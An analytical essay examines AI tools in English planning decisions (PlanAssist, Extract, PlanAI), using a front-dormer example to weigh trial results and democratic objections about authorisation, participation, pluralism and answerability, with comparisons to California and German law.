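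For the family's loft, the agents would check the form and drawings and compare them with maps and the "characteristics of the area". They would find the relevant policies, summarise the neighbours' letters and test the dormer against each policy. The tool would then recommend that the officer accept the application, with or without conditions, or decline it. Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning*, add that the tool drafts the report, including the rationale, any conditions and exact citations for the policies. The officer can open each part of the analysis to see the information behind it, and can change or overrule any recommendation.

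Most of these steps mix clerical work with the application of an open term.

| Step | Clerical part | Where an open term comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Check the application | Is a drawing missing? Do the plans match the form? | How to describe the area around the house |
| Find policies and earlier decisions | Is the house in a conservation area? | Which earlier decisions are comparable |
| Summarise comments | How many people wrote, and from which addresses? | Which objections are the important ones |
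| Test against policies | Is the dormer below a stated height? | Does it respect the street's character and the neighbours' amenity? |
| Draft the report | Address, description, planning history | The reasons, and the conditions that would make the dormer acceptable |
| Recommend an outcome | Almost none if any policy is open | How to balance everything above |

MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) describes the tool as handling "administrative work that sits alongside decision-making", and promises that officers will still balance the competing considerations. The officer does make the final judgement, but the tool makes an initial one, because it cannot recommend approval of a front dormer without assessing in some way whether the dormer harms the street. The ministry's post does not mention that the tool makes recommendations. Faculty's account does, and the company's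 chief executive also refers to "clear recommendations" in the government's press release, *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026).

The best defence of the arrangement is that planning has long relied on drafts written by other people. Junior planners write reports for senior ones, and committees rely on reports from officers. Few people would say that a councillor gives up their judgement by reading one. An AI draft that cites the right policy may well be better than what a tired officer would have written alone.

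Still, a junior planner has often visited the street, and a council with ten junior planners gets ten readings of "character". The tool would apply something closer to one reading to a very large number of streets. Maltby and Leow count 326,200 applications a year in 317 councils, about 70 per cent of them for small renovations. That is roughly 228,000 small applications a year, or 720 for an average council. The readings would still vary somewhat, since the tool works from each council's own policies. But many local policies use much the same words, and any slight bias in how the model interprets those words would recur across those councils.

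The tool also sorts applications, which the government calls triage. This step may separate the core of a concept from its halo, even though it sounds clerical. Officials speak of "routine" or "straightforward" applications and give loft conversions as an example, so they mostly define routine by the type of work. But an invisible rooflight and a contested front dormer are both loft conversions. If triage sends both down the same quick route, it treats the hard question about the dormer as an easy one before any officer has looked at the file.

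Maltby and Leow report that people now use AI to write objections and that councils receive more of them than ever, which makes summarising comments more useful than it used to be. A summary can make the one letter that mentions a bathroom window easier to find among forty near-identical ones. It can also leave that letter out, and the Ashdown Forest case shows why that matters. Even a perfect summary covers only the people who commented. Ruiz-Tagle cites case law under which the authority must also consider reasonable members of the public who made no comment, and an officer has to do that from knowledge of the place.

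Larter and Thacker write that the tool records its work at every step, which creates "a clear chain of thought" and an audit trail. An officer could use the trail to discover that the tool read a superseded drawing. The trail is weaker evidence of why the tool assessed the dormer as harmful, because a model's verdict may not depend on the authorities it cites, as *Cited but Not Consulted* found.

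### Extract, the clerical tool

A second tool, Extract, has a much more clerical task. It turns old planning documents and maps, some with handwritten notes, into data that other software can use. MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026) announced that every planning authority in England could use it for free. According to the Incubator for AI's *Building better planning*, extracting the key information takes two minutes.

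The government expects Extract to save an average council about 255 hours a year. Across 317 councils that would be roughly 81,000 hours, or about a third of the 250,000 hours the government estimates officers spend checking such documents by hand. The first national datasets are to cover conservation areas, protected trees and Article 4 directions, which remove the right to do certain work without applying for permission.

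An error in this data is factual, and someone can correct it by checking the original map, but it can still have legal consequences. If Extract wrongly leaves a house outside a conservation area, the officer may never consider the open legal question of whether a dormer on that house preserves the area's character. However, a clerk copying the map could make the same mistake, and published maps give neighbours a chance to spot it.

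### From a prototype to fifteen councils

The government put the assessment tool out to tender in November 2025. Bidders had to build a working prototype, which planners and other experts assessed. The contract went to the Google companies and Faculty in February 2026. The government values the contract at £8.2 million. Dezeen's *UK government hires Google to develop AI planning tool* gives a figure of £6.9 million, and value added tax at 20 per cent would account for most of the difference.

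Three councils that had volunteered, Barnet, Camden and Dorset, began trials in May. MHCLG chose them to cover different kinds of place and computer systems. The aim was to cut the time for a householder application from eight weeks to four. In the longer term, the ministry wants "near instant processing for routine decisions".

That goal is hard to reconcile with the rest of the process. If neighbours have 21 days to comment, a four-week decision leaves one week for everything else, and a near-instant one leaves no time for comments. The government could mean that the tool will finish its analysis almost instantly once the comments are in, which is plausible. But it also promises that a qualified officer will review and approve every assessment, and an officer needs perhaps an hour to read the drawings, check the draft and think about the street. Making the whole decision near instant would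 mean cutting either the consultation or the review to almost nothing.

On 31 October, Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, reported that PlanAssist had cut assessment times for householder applications by up to 58 per cent. Urbanist Architecture's *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026) confirms that PlanAssist is the new name for the tool Augmented Planning Decisions. Twelve more councils, including Newcastle, Cumberland, Bristol and Westminster, are joining in three groups for a 12-month trial on live applications, though in June the ministry had planned for nine. The government now intends to offer the tool to every council in England by the end of 2027, and councils can decline it.

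### What the 58 per cent measures

The 58 per cent figure refers to the time officers spend on assessment tasks. Applicants' total wait would not necessarily fall by as much, because applications are also held up by missing drawings, consultation replies and sign-off. It is also not entirely clear how typical the saving is. Google DeepMind's summary gives the figure as "up to" 58 per cent, which suggests a best case, while Urbanist Architecture understands Google to mean the average officer's time.

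A saving of this size may or may not have reduced the time officers spend on judgement. Suppose an assessment used to take five hours and now takes 2.1, saving 2.9 hours. If clerical work took up 3.5 of the original five hours, the whole saving could have come from that work, leaving the officer as much time as before to think about the roofline. If clerical work took up only 2.5 hours, at least 24 minutes of the saving must have come from reading, thinking or writing reasons. A breakdown by task would show where the time was saved.

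Automating clerical work alone can save a lot of time. City AM's *Councils turn to AI to boost housebuilding* reports that Milton Keynes uses AI to check whether applicants have sent the right documents, which the council says saves an average of around eight days per application. This check does not require interpreting terms like "character". Councils can therefore speed up applications without letting software recommend outcomes, though recommendations might save more time.

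Time does not measure how well the tool applied the open terms, and other measures would need careful interpretation, including how often officers depart from the recommendation. If they overrule it in 3 per cent of cases, the tool may be very good, or the officers may have stopped checking, a tendency known as automation bias. The figure would be more informative if it were possible to separate easy cases, such as rear extensions that nobody minded, from hard ones, such as front dormers that neighbours disagreed about, because the easy cases will usually outnumber the hard ones.

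Only applicants can appeal, which limits the value of appeals as a check on the tool, even though the inspector works for a different body and so seems more independent. Neighbours who dislike a permission can only ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful, which is expensive and does not reopen the planning merits. If the tool leaned towards refusal, there would be more appeals, and inspectors would overturn some of the refusals. A tool that leaned towards approval would lead to fewer appeals and so look like an improvement on this measure, even as more roofs were altered.

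The ministry's June account made expansion depend on "clear benefits and value in practice", and the only numerical target was the four weeks. Urbanist Architecture notes that the early results do not establish that the tool increases refusals, but the results don't rule this out either.

The larger trial allows a better test because its twelve councils join in three groups, so those still waiting could be compared with those already using the tool. Someone would have to record refusal rates, reasons and appeals in all fifteen councils from the start, with separate records for proposals that raise a real question of character or amenity. These records would not show whether any particular dormer should be approved, but they would show whether the tool was changing the standard and in which direction. For example, a council might go from refusing half its front dormers to refusing a fifth.

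The Planning and Regeneration Committee of the London Assembly, which scrutinises the capital's mayor, is also investigating the use of AI in planning. Five of the fifteen trial councils are London boroughs. The Assembly's *How is AI being used in planning in London?* (2026) describes the investigation, which was still under way in late November, when the committee published *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs* (2026).

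Lauren Andres and Mike Raco of University College London have interviewed more than sixty planners and other professionals in England and compared the results with Beijing. *The Urbanism Hour* (2026), the Academy of Urbanism's notice for a talk on the two studies, refers to a considerable gap between what government and industry hope for and what happens in practice, and to cases where AI creates new burdens instead of removing old ones. Interviews cannot measure how often a tool gets dormers wrong, but they can reveal extra work that timing a single task would miss, such as an hour spent correcting a draft that took a minute to produce. The researchers' central question is whether AI should adapt to planning, or whether planning is already changing to suit AI. Redefining "character" as whatever a tool can find in a file would be an example of planning changing in this way.

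### Summarising what residents want

Councils are also starting to use software earlier in planning, when they write the policies that officers later apply. A draft local plan can attract thousands of comments, and MHCLG's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) describes weeks of reading and sorting before analysis can begin. The planning service for Cambridge and South Cambridgeshire worked with the University of Liverpool on PlanAI, which uses a language model to summarise the comments and is separate from PlanAssist. Local Government Lawyer's *New AI planning tool summarised thousands of public consultation pages in minutes* reports that the service tried PlanAI on three live consultations about planning guidance.

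According to MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), the first trial cut the time needed for analysis from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. Five more authorities then tested PlanAI, with efficiency gains of around 90 per cent. But some of them spent two to three weeks removing personal details, formatting the data and rerunning the tool until the output was usable. The ministry warns that the headline figures cover one part of a longer process, and this caveat would also apply to the 58 per cent figure.

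PlanAI gives no advice and does not weigh the comments, and the ministry calls its output impartial. This role is sensible and more modest than PlanAssist's, but the councils found that summarising still involves choices. Some thematic reports did not at first distinguish between issues raised by many people and those raised by few. If 200 residents object to taller roofs and two object to a bus stop, a report that lists "roof heights" and "bus stop" as two concerns is misleading overall, even though each entry is accurate. Greenwich had three months to process 3,000 comments from 600 respondents and revise its plan. It found that the tool attached some comments to the wrong policies, and that overlapping policies made this worse.

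The councils concluded from the tagging errors that they should write clearer policy names and structure the plan so that the software could code it. This may well make the plan better for human readers too, but it is also a small instance of planning changing to suit the tool. A comment that a new estate would make the village feel like a suburb touches on height, materials, traffic and something else that is hard to name. Such a comment may be the most informative thing anyone writes about character, but a plan divided into neat categories has no obvious place for it.

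Greater Cambridge also let people opt out of the AI summary. In its latest local plan consultation, around 5 per cent did so, and officers analysed those responses by hand. The planning teams thought this struck the right balance because it avoided discouraging people from taking part. Officers could also use the responses they read in full to check the summary. However, people who distrust AI are unlikely to be a representative sample, so a random 5 per cent would make a better check.

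Errors at this stage could do more lasting damage than a mistake about one dormer, since a local plan guides decisions for years. They are also easier to catch, because the comments and the draft plan are public, residents can complain that a summary misses their point, and councillors vote on the result.

### Where measuring is enough

Singapore took a different approach with e-PlanCheck, which its government began developing around 2000. The software compared a three-dimensional computer model of a building with coded regulations on matters such as fire escapes and wheelchair access. A rule on the minimum width of a door suits this kind of check because the designer and the official can both measure the door, and either can prove it if the software is wrong.

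Even so, a checker of this kind relies on people to label the model. If a designer marks a corridor as a storeroom, the software may apply the wrong width requirement and pass the corridor. The remaining judgement is mostly about how to classify spaces, which an inspector can settle by looking at the building, without having to decide how attractive a corridor should be.

Such systems seem easier to build elsewhere partly because of when planning conflicts are settled. *From Vision to Reality* (Othengrafen, Sievers and Reinecke, 2025) draws on a review of 32 articles and eight interviews, including with planning authorities in European cities such as Vienna and Helsinki. In its simplified model, planners balance conflicting interests while they draw up the formal plan, politicians approve it, and building permission follows in line with the plan. If the plan fixes heights and building lines,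 much of the later check is measurement. English law leaves far more of the balancing to the individual application, which is where PlanAssist works. The contrast is not absolute, since the German rule that a building must fit into its surroundings brings an open term into the permission stage as well.

Othengrafen and colleagues conclude that AI in planning only suggests alternatives, and that planners have to make the decisions. That is right about who is responsible, but it leaves open how much a finished report influences planners.

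National legislation in England has long allowed many rear dormers without a planning application if they meet certain limits. One limit is on the volume they add to the roof, which is 40 cubic metres for a terraced house, and software could check it from a decent set of drawings. The legislation also requires materials of a similar appearance to the existing house, and "similar" is an open term, though a small one. A dormer on the front slope facing a road generally needs an application, whatever its volume. Some of the easiest cases therefore never reach a planning officer, and those that do are more likely to require a judgement about the street than the word "routine" suggests.

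## The democratic objections to algorithmic discretion

Suppose the larger English trial finds that councils using PlanAssist refuse the same share of front dormers as before. Some residents might accept that the tool matches the officers and still ask why it, or the company that built it, should have any say over what "character" means. They could object over who has the authority to settle the meaning, who gets to argue about it, how far it may differ from place to place, and who answers for the result. A council could meet one of these objections without meeting the others.

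### Authorisation

1. A legislature that uses an open term entrusts the choice of its meaning to a particular body, which answers to voters or to people they elected.
2. If software supplies the meaning, the choice passes to a system and its supplier, and the legislature entrusted nothing to either.
3. So the decision rests on a choice that nobody with authority made.

The best reply is that the authorised body can adopt the system openly and remain answerable for it. *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) develops this reply for American law. Congress may delegate power to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the courts are far more hostile to delegating lawmaking power to private parties. Coglianese and Lehr think software passes both tests quite easily. In *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, published in The Regulatory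 Review, they write that an algorithm, unlike a private party, has no interests of its own to serve. Officials also have to give a predictive model a mathematical goal before they can run it, and a goal that precise more than meets the intelligible principle requirement.

Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, adds that software may carry out the legislature's wishes more reliably than people do. When an agency relies on thousands of officials, some may shirk, take bribes or follow their own preferences. Software works toward the goal its designers set, and having to state that goal may push legislators to write clearer statutes.

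This works well when the legislature has a goal that someone can state precisely, such as finding the restaurants most likely to fail a hygiene inspection. It works badly for the dormer, because a precise goal, such as minimising the share of refusals that inspectors overturn, isn't the one in the statute, and a programmer has no more authority than the model to substitute it. Coglianese and Lehr accept a similar point. They write that deciding a rule's content involves choices about whom to regulate and what to demand of them, and that learning algorithms cannot make the value judgements in those choices.

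Language models weaken the reply further. In 2017 officials had to define a goal before a system could work. An officer can now ask in plain English whether a dormer respects the street, and nobody at the council has to define "respects". The developer trained the model towards general goals, such as giving helpful answers, that are unrelated to planning. Using the system therefore no longer requires anyone to state a principle, and the reply depends entirely on how openly the council adopts the tool.

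Goldsmith and Yang (2026), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, warn that cities which treat AI as a technical purchase may hand value-laden decisions to designers the public never sees. Coglianese and Lehr (2018), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, think an authority can meet legal demands for transparency by explaining a system's purpose, design and basic functioning. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* argues for placing duties on private AI suppliers themselves, so that communities, not only experts, can exercise control.

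Coglianese compares software to a thermometer. An official who fines a company for storing food too warm doesn't have to explain how the thermometer works, only show that it is accurate. An authority could test software in a similar way: officials would decide a random sample of the same cases independently, and a panel of experts would examine the differences. But a thermometer can be checked against the actual temperature, whereas if the software and an officer disagree about a dormer, the panel has to decide what "character" means before it can say which of them was wrong.

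That suggests a use for the test that Coglianese didn't have in mind. A council could publish the tool's assessments of fifty real dormers, with photographs, and ask councillors to vote on whether they want that reading of the policy. It would have to repeat the exercise whenever the supplier changed the model. This would answer most of the authorisation objection. If the council merely signed up for a national tool, it would authorise the software but not its reading of the policy.

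### Participation

1. An open term leaves its meaning to argument, and the people a decision affects are entitled to take part in that argument.
2. They take part only if a good argument can change the reading. Supplying data is not enough.
3. A system counts, sorts or summarises what people send, and then applies a reading it already has.
4. So a system that supplies the reading shuts people out, even if it processes every letter.

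Neighbours can give the council facts, such as that number 14 already has a dormer. They can also argue about what "character" means, for example by writing that the council should judge the street from the school gate, where the unbroken roofs are most visible. Many digital services collect only the facts. Goldsmith and Yang describe a Norwegian municipal chatbot, Kommune-Kari, whose anonymised conversations staff analyse to find out what residents keep having trouble with. This probably improves the service, but a resident who asks the chatbot a question is not arguing with anyone about what a standard means.

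Language models have made the third premise less secure. A model's assessment may change in response to the letter about the school gate, but it may also change because a developer's statement looks official. An argument must be able to change the interpretation of the standard on its merits, and someone has to judge those merits.

Defenders of software point to the volume of comments. Coglianese and Lehr suggested in 2017 that programs might read and summarise public comments on proposed rules, and American agencies had been using automated tools to sort comments since 1997. Three officers working full time for three months have about 1,400 hours between them. If they receive 3,000 comments, they can spend 28 minutes on each, but only if they do no other work, including revising the plan. Without software, they will skim some of the comments. Software that groups 200 copies of the same letter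 gives them more time for the others.

When an algorithm summarises objections for an official, it raises the question of whether those objections have been heard. English judges have considered a similar question about people who assist decision-makers. Estates Gazette reports a Court of Appeal case about appeal planning officers, assistants who write reasoned recommendations for planning inspectors. The court found nothing unfair in the parties not having seen the recommendation, but the inspector had also considered the written representations, documents and photographs. The ruling therefore supports using a recommendation alongside the written representations, but not in place of them.

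A High Court case illustrates another requirement of being heard. Benjamin Butterworth wanted to extend his top-floor flat into the roof of a Victorian terrace in Bayswater, London. The terrace had V-shaped "butterfly" roofs behind a straight parapet. Planning inspectors had already decided two appeals there. One refused an extension in 2001 because it would show above the parapet, and another allowed one in 2011 because nobody could see it from a public place. Butterworth's agents argued that both inspectors had treated visibility as decisive, and that his extension would be hidden too. The third inspector agreed that it would not be readily visible from the ground, but refused it because the hidden roofs also contributed to the terrace's character.

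The inspector wrote that she had taken account of the earlier decisions, particularly the limited visibility of the extensions and the earlier alterations to some of the roofs. Mr Justice Lindblom (2015), in *Butterworth v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government*, found this inadequate and quashed the decision. She was free to disagree with her colleagues, but she owed Butterworth "an express and unambiguous explanation", which could have been short but had to deal with his agents' points.

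Her sentence about the earlier decisions resembles what a good summarising tool would produce. It named the right issues and misreported nothing, but it did not answer the argument. A summary can help an objector by bringing an argument to the officer's attention. But the objector has been heard only when someone with the power to change the outcome has considered the argument and, if it matters to the result, answered it. If 200 people made the same point, one answer can serve them all.

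A council could test a summarising tool by collecting old letters that changed an officer's mind and checking whether the tool's summaries still contain the argument that persuaded the officer. A tool would fail if it reported "concerns about roof heights" when the letter explained why roof heights matter on that particular hill.

### Pluralism

1. Legislators leave some terms open so that different places can read them differently.
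2. If hundreds of councils use one system and officers mostly follow it, local readings will move towards the system's reading.
3. So local variety shrinks without anyone having decided to reduce it.

A shared tool could quickly narrow the differences between councils, even if officers can overrule it whenever they like. Suppose one council refuses 50 per cent of ordinary front dormers and another refuses 20 per cent, and both adopt a tool that recommends refusing 35 per cent. If officers follow it in 80 per cent of cases, chosen without regard to difficulty, and decide the rest as before, the first council will refuse 38 per cent and the second 32 per cent. The gap falls from 30 points to six.

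The second premise is a prediction that could be wrong. PlanAssist works from each council's own policies, so it might recommend refusing 45 per cent of applications in the first council and 25 per cent in the second. The gap between their refusal rates would then be 22 points. The fifteen trial councils could test the prediction by comparing the spread of their refusal rates before and after adopting the tool.

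Those who favour a common system reply that consistency is a form of fairness, and that much of the variation between human officials' decisions is arbitrary. Coglianese and Lai's *Assessing Automated Administration* also starts from the well-documented errors and biases of human officials.

| Decision | Who differs | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum applications granted, United States | Judges who received cases at random | 5% | 88% |
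| Disability benefits granted, United States | The 15 most active judges in one office | Under 10% | Over 90% |
| Planning refusals overturned on appeal, England | 284 councils | 13.5% | 46.7% |

Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, takes the asylum figures from *Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. The asylum figures are the best evidence of arbitrariness in the table, because random allocation makes it unlikely that one judge received much weaker cases than another. Coglianese reports the disability figures, which show that three judges in one office granted no more than 30 per cent of applications, while three others granted more than 70 per cent.

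Smulian's *Research finds significant variation in planning decisions being overturned after council refusal* reports an analysis by the consultancy Gapsense of 70,942 planning appeals decided between 2021 and 2025. Inspectors overturned 31.1 per cent of refusals nationally, but 46.7 per cent in Broxtowe and 13.5 per cent in North Kesteven. Some of this variation could be luck. For a council with 60 appeals, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about six percentage points, so among nearly 300 councils of that size, one or two might land near the ends of the range. But the average was closer to 250 appeals per council, which gives a standard deviation of about three points, and luck would then hardly ever produce such extremes.

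The cases also differ. Inspectors overturned 63.7 per cent of refusals after a public inquiry but 30 per cent on written representations, probably in part because different kinds of scheme go to inquiry. The Planning Inspectorate's *Is your appeal decision written in the stars* (2026) disagrees with people who think that written representations lower their chances, and stresses that inspectors take pride in their decisions whatever the procedure. So although the Gapsense figures show that councils' refusals fare very differently on appeal, they don't show that two councils would treat the same dormer differently.

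Even perfect evidence of variation would not show which variation is unfair. *Noise* is about *unwanted* variability. If two officers in one council would decide the same dormer differently, whether the family gets its bedroom depends on which officer handles the application, and hardly anyone wants that. But if Camden and Dorset would decide it differently, that may be because their residents want different things and elected different councillors. A system shared across councils treats both kinds of variation as error.

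Tasioulas also distinguishes inconsistent decisions that break the law from those that fall within a range the law leaves open. The second kind less obviously violates the rule of law. Disagreements about an ordinary front dormer are mostly of the second kind.

English planning law already has a way of dealing with disagreements between inspectors. Lindblom relied on a 1993 judgment in which Lord Justice Mann explained that inspectors should normally decide like cases alike but need not always do so. An inspector who disagrees with an earlier decision must weigh it and give reasons for departing from it, which puts the disagreement on record. The reasons can be brief when the disagreement is about aesthetics. If every council used the same system to interpret "character", there might be few disagreements to record.

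Software could support this arrangement instead of replacing it. A tool could find every decision on a roof extension in the same street, show the officer where the draft decision departs from them and prompt the officer to explain why. This would have helped Butterworth's inspector, and it would make officers in one council more consistent without making Camden's decisions more like Dorset's. The case for such a tool also fits language models better than the argument in *Noise* does. Sunstein praises algorithms because they give the same result in identical cases, but a language model may change its answer when an architect words the application differently.

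### Answerability

1. Officials owe people reasons for a decision, and the reasons should come from someone who can take responsibility for it.
2. A system can write reasons but cannot take responsibility.
3. So a decision that a system in effect made falls short of what officials owe, even if the result is right.

Tasioulas gives the fullest defence of this view. He argues against replacing appellate judges with algorithms, so applying his argument to an officer who accepts a recommendation takes a further step. He begins with a passage in Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves by trial and error and prescribes without explanation. The other treats free citizens, learns from them, explains the illness and prescribes nothing until they agree. Even if both cured the same number of people, the free citizens would have received something more.

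For Tasioulas, explanations also matter because they can show respect for people's capacity to reason about their own conduct. An explanation shows this respect only if ordinary people can understand it and it justifies the decision. Tasioulas mentions a model that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs. It was often right, but snow is no reason to call an animal a wolf. The justification must also have helped to produce the decision. Tasioulas calls one written afterwards, which played no part in the result, a kind of fool's gold. The law professor Eugene Volokh would drop this condition and accept an AI judge whose opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers.

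Even good explanations would not make an algorithm's designers answerable for each decision in the way a judge is. A human judge commits to following the law and to each decision as a correct application of it, and the losing party can hold the judge to both commitments. The designers are responsible for the system as a whole, to everyone it affects, but none of them decided to refuse a particular family permission to build a dormer.

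The obvious reply is that officials' stated reasons may not be their real ones either. An officer who dislikes the applicant's architect can cite the roofline as the reason for a refusal, and may sincerely believe it. Tasioulas accepts that people are often something of a black box too, but answers that human judgement at least offers the possibility of living up to the ideal, though that is little comfort to a family whose officer fell short of the ideal.

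A better answer is that insincere reasons still constrain the person who gives them. In *Butterworth*, the judge tested the inspector's written reasons, found a gap and sent the appeal back for a fresh decision, without having to discover what she really thought. An officer whose written reasons must pass such a test cannot refuse a dormer on just any ground. But if written reasons matter because others can test them, that also helps the case for PlanAssist, since a court can test a report that the software drafted and an officer signed.

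The remaining difference appears when someone asks a question that the report doesn't cover. The family's architect might ask whether lead cladding or a narrower window would have made the dormer acceptable. An officer who has worked through the case can answer, and can be expected to stand by the answer when the revised plans arrive. An officer who accepted the draft without examining it can only ask the tool again. The tool's answer may well be excellent, but the tool has no authority to stand by it. The objection is therefore strong against recommendations that officers accept without examination, and fairly weak against those they have worked through themselves.

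Coglianese worries that an automated state could be accurate and fair but lack empathy, and he suggests that courts recognise a right to human empathy instead of a right to a human decision. People could then explain their situation to someone who listens, without having to accept all the flaws of human decision-making. This might suit a benefits claim with precise conditions, but the parents of the disabled child would presumably want the person listening to have the power to approve the bedroom.

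### The case that AI makes officials more accountable

The objections so far assume that software takes judgement away from officials. Goldsmith and Yang argue that it mostly redistributes judgement, and that both discretion and accountability can increase as a result. Discretion and accountability are usually thought to conflict, because supervisors find it harder to check officials who vary their decisions to suit the case. Software could ease this conflict by taking over routine work, which leaves officials more time for hard cases, and by recording what they do.

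Their paper is mainly conceptual, but it describes several real systems. In the Swedish municipality of Mölndal, software handled routine eligibility checks for social assistance, and caseworkers spent more time with clients. In Malmö, caseworkers could hold follow-up meetings more often. The caseworkers had helped set the rules, which gave them a sense of ownership. In Valencia, the regional government uses a program called SALER to flag possible irregularities in public contracts, and inspectors decide what the warnings mean.

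These cases support automating the clerical part of an official's work. They are weaker evidence for a tool that recommends how to apply an open term, because people still decided the open question in each case. Two other examples in the paper are less encouraging. Danish job centres gave caseworkers a prediction of each client's risk of long-term unemployment, and some caseworkers noticed that the scores encouraged them to concentrate on easier clients. Brazilian environmental police officers reported that dashboards led them to plan patrols around what the system measured, such as patrol frequency, and to rely less on their own judgement of the situation.

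Goldsmith and Yang distinguish accountability to supervisors, to professional standards and to citizens. Records of every decision mainly strengthen accountability to supervisors. They could help a planning manager discover that one officer refuses twice as many dormers as colleagues do. But if the manager also counts how often each officer overrules the tool, officers may stop overruling it, and the family would then be dealing with an officer who is accountable to the manager but hardly to them. The Danish caseworkers also discussed borderline cases with one another to work out how to interpret the scores. A planning team could do the same with front dormers, which would strengthen professional accountability more than a dashboard would.

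### Replacing the open term with measurable rules

An elected body can avoid most of these problems by removing the open term. California has done much of this for housing. Its Housing Accountability Act sharply limits a city's power to refuse a housing project that meets the city's objective standards. The Act defines these as standards "involving no personal or subjective judgment by a public official" that anyone can verify against a benchmark available to both the applicant and the official. A 2017 law also requires cities that have fallen behind on their housing targets to approve qualifying projects that meet such standards, without exercising discretion.

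Courts apply the definition strictly. San Mateo, a city south of San Francisco, refused to approve a ten-flat building because its guidelines required a transition or step in height between buildings that differed by more than one storey. In *California Renters Legal Advocacy and Education Fund v. City of San Mateo* (2021), a state appeal court held that this guideline was not objective. An official can count storeys without personal judgement, but needs it to decide what counts as a transition.

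Measurable rules stand up well to the four objections. Elected councillors vote on the numbers, residents can argue about them beforehand, and each city can choose its own. An applicant whose plan is 20 centimetres over a limit knows why the city refused it and can check the measurement, even if software made it. The rules also protect people who had little say under the open term, because those who would have lived in a refused building often have no vote in the city that refused it.

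An English council that wrote such rules for front dormers would see their drawbacks. It might allow a dormer that is no wider than half the roof, sits at least half a metre above the eaves and lines up with the windows below. It would then have to permit a clumsy dormer that meets these limits and refuse a beautiful one that is five centimetres too wide. To protect unbroken rows, the council could ban front dormers wherever fewer than a quarter of the houses have one. But once five houses in a street of twenty had dormers, the other fifteen owners could all build them, whereas an officer with discretion could allow the sixth and refuse the tenth.

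The council would also have to foresee the family with the disabled child and write an exception, or the rule would exclude them. Neighbours would lose the chance to argue about a particular house, because an official with no discretion could not act on their arguments. The numbers would become dated, although residents would at least know what they were and when the council adopted them.

California's approach also weakens local democracy, because the state legislature imposed it. Cities may choose their numbers, but they have largely lost the option of refusing housing on unmeasurable grounds. State legislators were also elected, and they had reason to think that cities were using open terms to keep new housing out. Both sides therefore had democratic arguments, and the state gave more weight to housing.

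A council could combine the two forms by approving any dormer that meets the numbers and having an officer judge the rest against the open standard. Missing a number would then lead to a closer look instead of a refusal. This would help the beautiful dormer and the family's bedroom, but a clumsy dormer that met the numbers would still be approved.

### One dormer and a whole city plan

The objections have different force when a council uses AI to write policy. Suppose a city asks a language model to draft its next local plan from the old plan, the housing figures and 10,000 public comments. The draft would determine where the city may build towers and which streets it should protect, and it would contain the wording that officers later apply to dormers.

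| Objection | One front dormer | A whole city plan |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Strong if the council only bought the tool, weak if councillors approved its reading | Strong if councillors pass a draft they barely know, weak if they debated the main choices |
| Participation | Weak if the officer reads the letters | Strong, because nobody can read everything closely |
| Pluralism | Weak for one house, strong across hundreds of councils | Strong if many cities draft with the same model |
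| Answerability | Strong if the officer merely accepts the draft | Weaker, because councillors answer for the plan in public |

The argument from volume hardly applies to the dormer. A typical loft extension might attract five letters, which an officer can read in a quarter of an hour. A summary would save very little time, so there is little reason to risk leaving out an argument. With 10,000 comments, the officers need help, and the participation objection depends on whether they can find the arguments that ought to change the plan.

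Answerability matters most when a council refuses permission for a dormer, because it is telling a particular family that it may not build a bedroom. A council's plan is a general policy, and councillors can defend it at meetings and elections even if they didn't write any of it.

Authorising a city plan drafted by a model takes more than a final vote. Coglianese and Lehr imagine a workplace safety agency that simulates how employers would respond to several possible regulations and lets the program select the one that best serves the agency's goal. People write both the options and the goal. A city could similarly simulate how developers would respond to three height limits and select the one that produces the most homes for the least loss of daylight. Somebody must decide how much daylight a home is worth, and that decision is a large part of the plan. Councillors can vote on it if the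 report sets it out, but they cannot vote on a fourth height limit that nobody simulated or a way of protecting the old streets that the model left out of its draft.

Pluralism is also a greater concern for the plan. If councils write their own policies, a shared assessment tool at least works from different texts. If the same few models also draft the policies, Camden and Dorset may end up with much the same paragraph on character, and it would then be reasonable for the tool to apply it the same way in both places. A council could guard against this by having residents and officers write that paragraph, starting from photographs of streets they want to keep, before anyone asks a model for a draft.

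## What the law keeps for human decision

A council that rejected the democratic objections would still have to obey the law on automated decisions. Several European legal systems let software issue some public decisions by itself but reserve others for people, often those that involve discretion. Software can still be allowed to decide a question about "the character of the area", because many lawyers regard applying an indeterminate concept as judgement rather than discretion.

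### The gap in the German rule

Since 2017, § 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a decision entirely by machine if a legal provision allows automation for that type of decision and the decision leaves the authority neither discretion nor an assessment margin. Ludwigs and Velling (2023), in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*, explain that the provision can be a statute, a regulation or a by-law, but not the authority's own internal guidelines. Their examples include online vehicle registration and notices for the broadcasting fee. The parliamentary committee that proposed § 35a reasoned that exercising discretion and assessing an individual case both require an act of human will.

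The German rule that a new building must fit into its surroundings gives the authority neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. So § 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act would not stop a legislator from authorising software to decide whether a dormer fits in, although the municipality would often still have to consent.

Some German commentators would read § 35a as also excluding indeterminate concepts without an assessment margin from full automation. They argue that the legislator excluded assessment margins because indeterminate concepts are hard to apply, and that concepts without a margin can be just as hard. Ludwigs and Velling answer that the wording hardly allows this reading and the drafting history does not support it. They contrast § 35a with the tax and social security codes, which allow full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the case.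 A difficult indeterminate concept would be such a reason.

They also think a companion rule makes the gap less serious in practice. If a party reports relevant facts that the automated procedure would have missed, the authority must take them into account, and an official may have to take over. But a dispute about a dormer need not be about facts. If a program had all the facts right but applied a threshold that nobody with authority chose, the rule would not send the case to an official.

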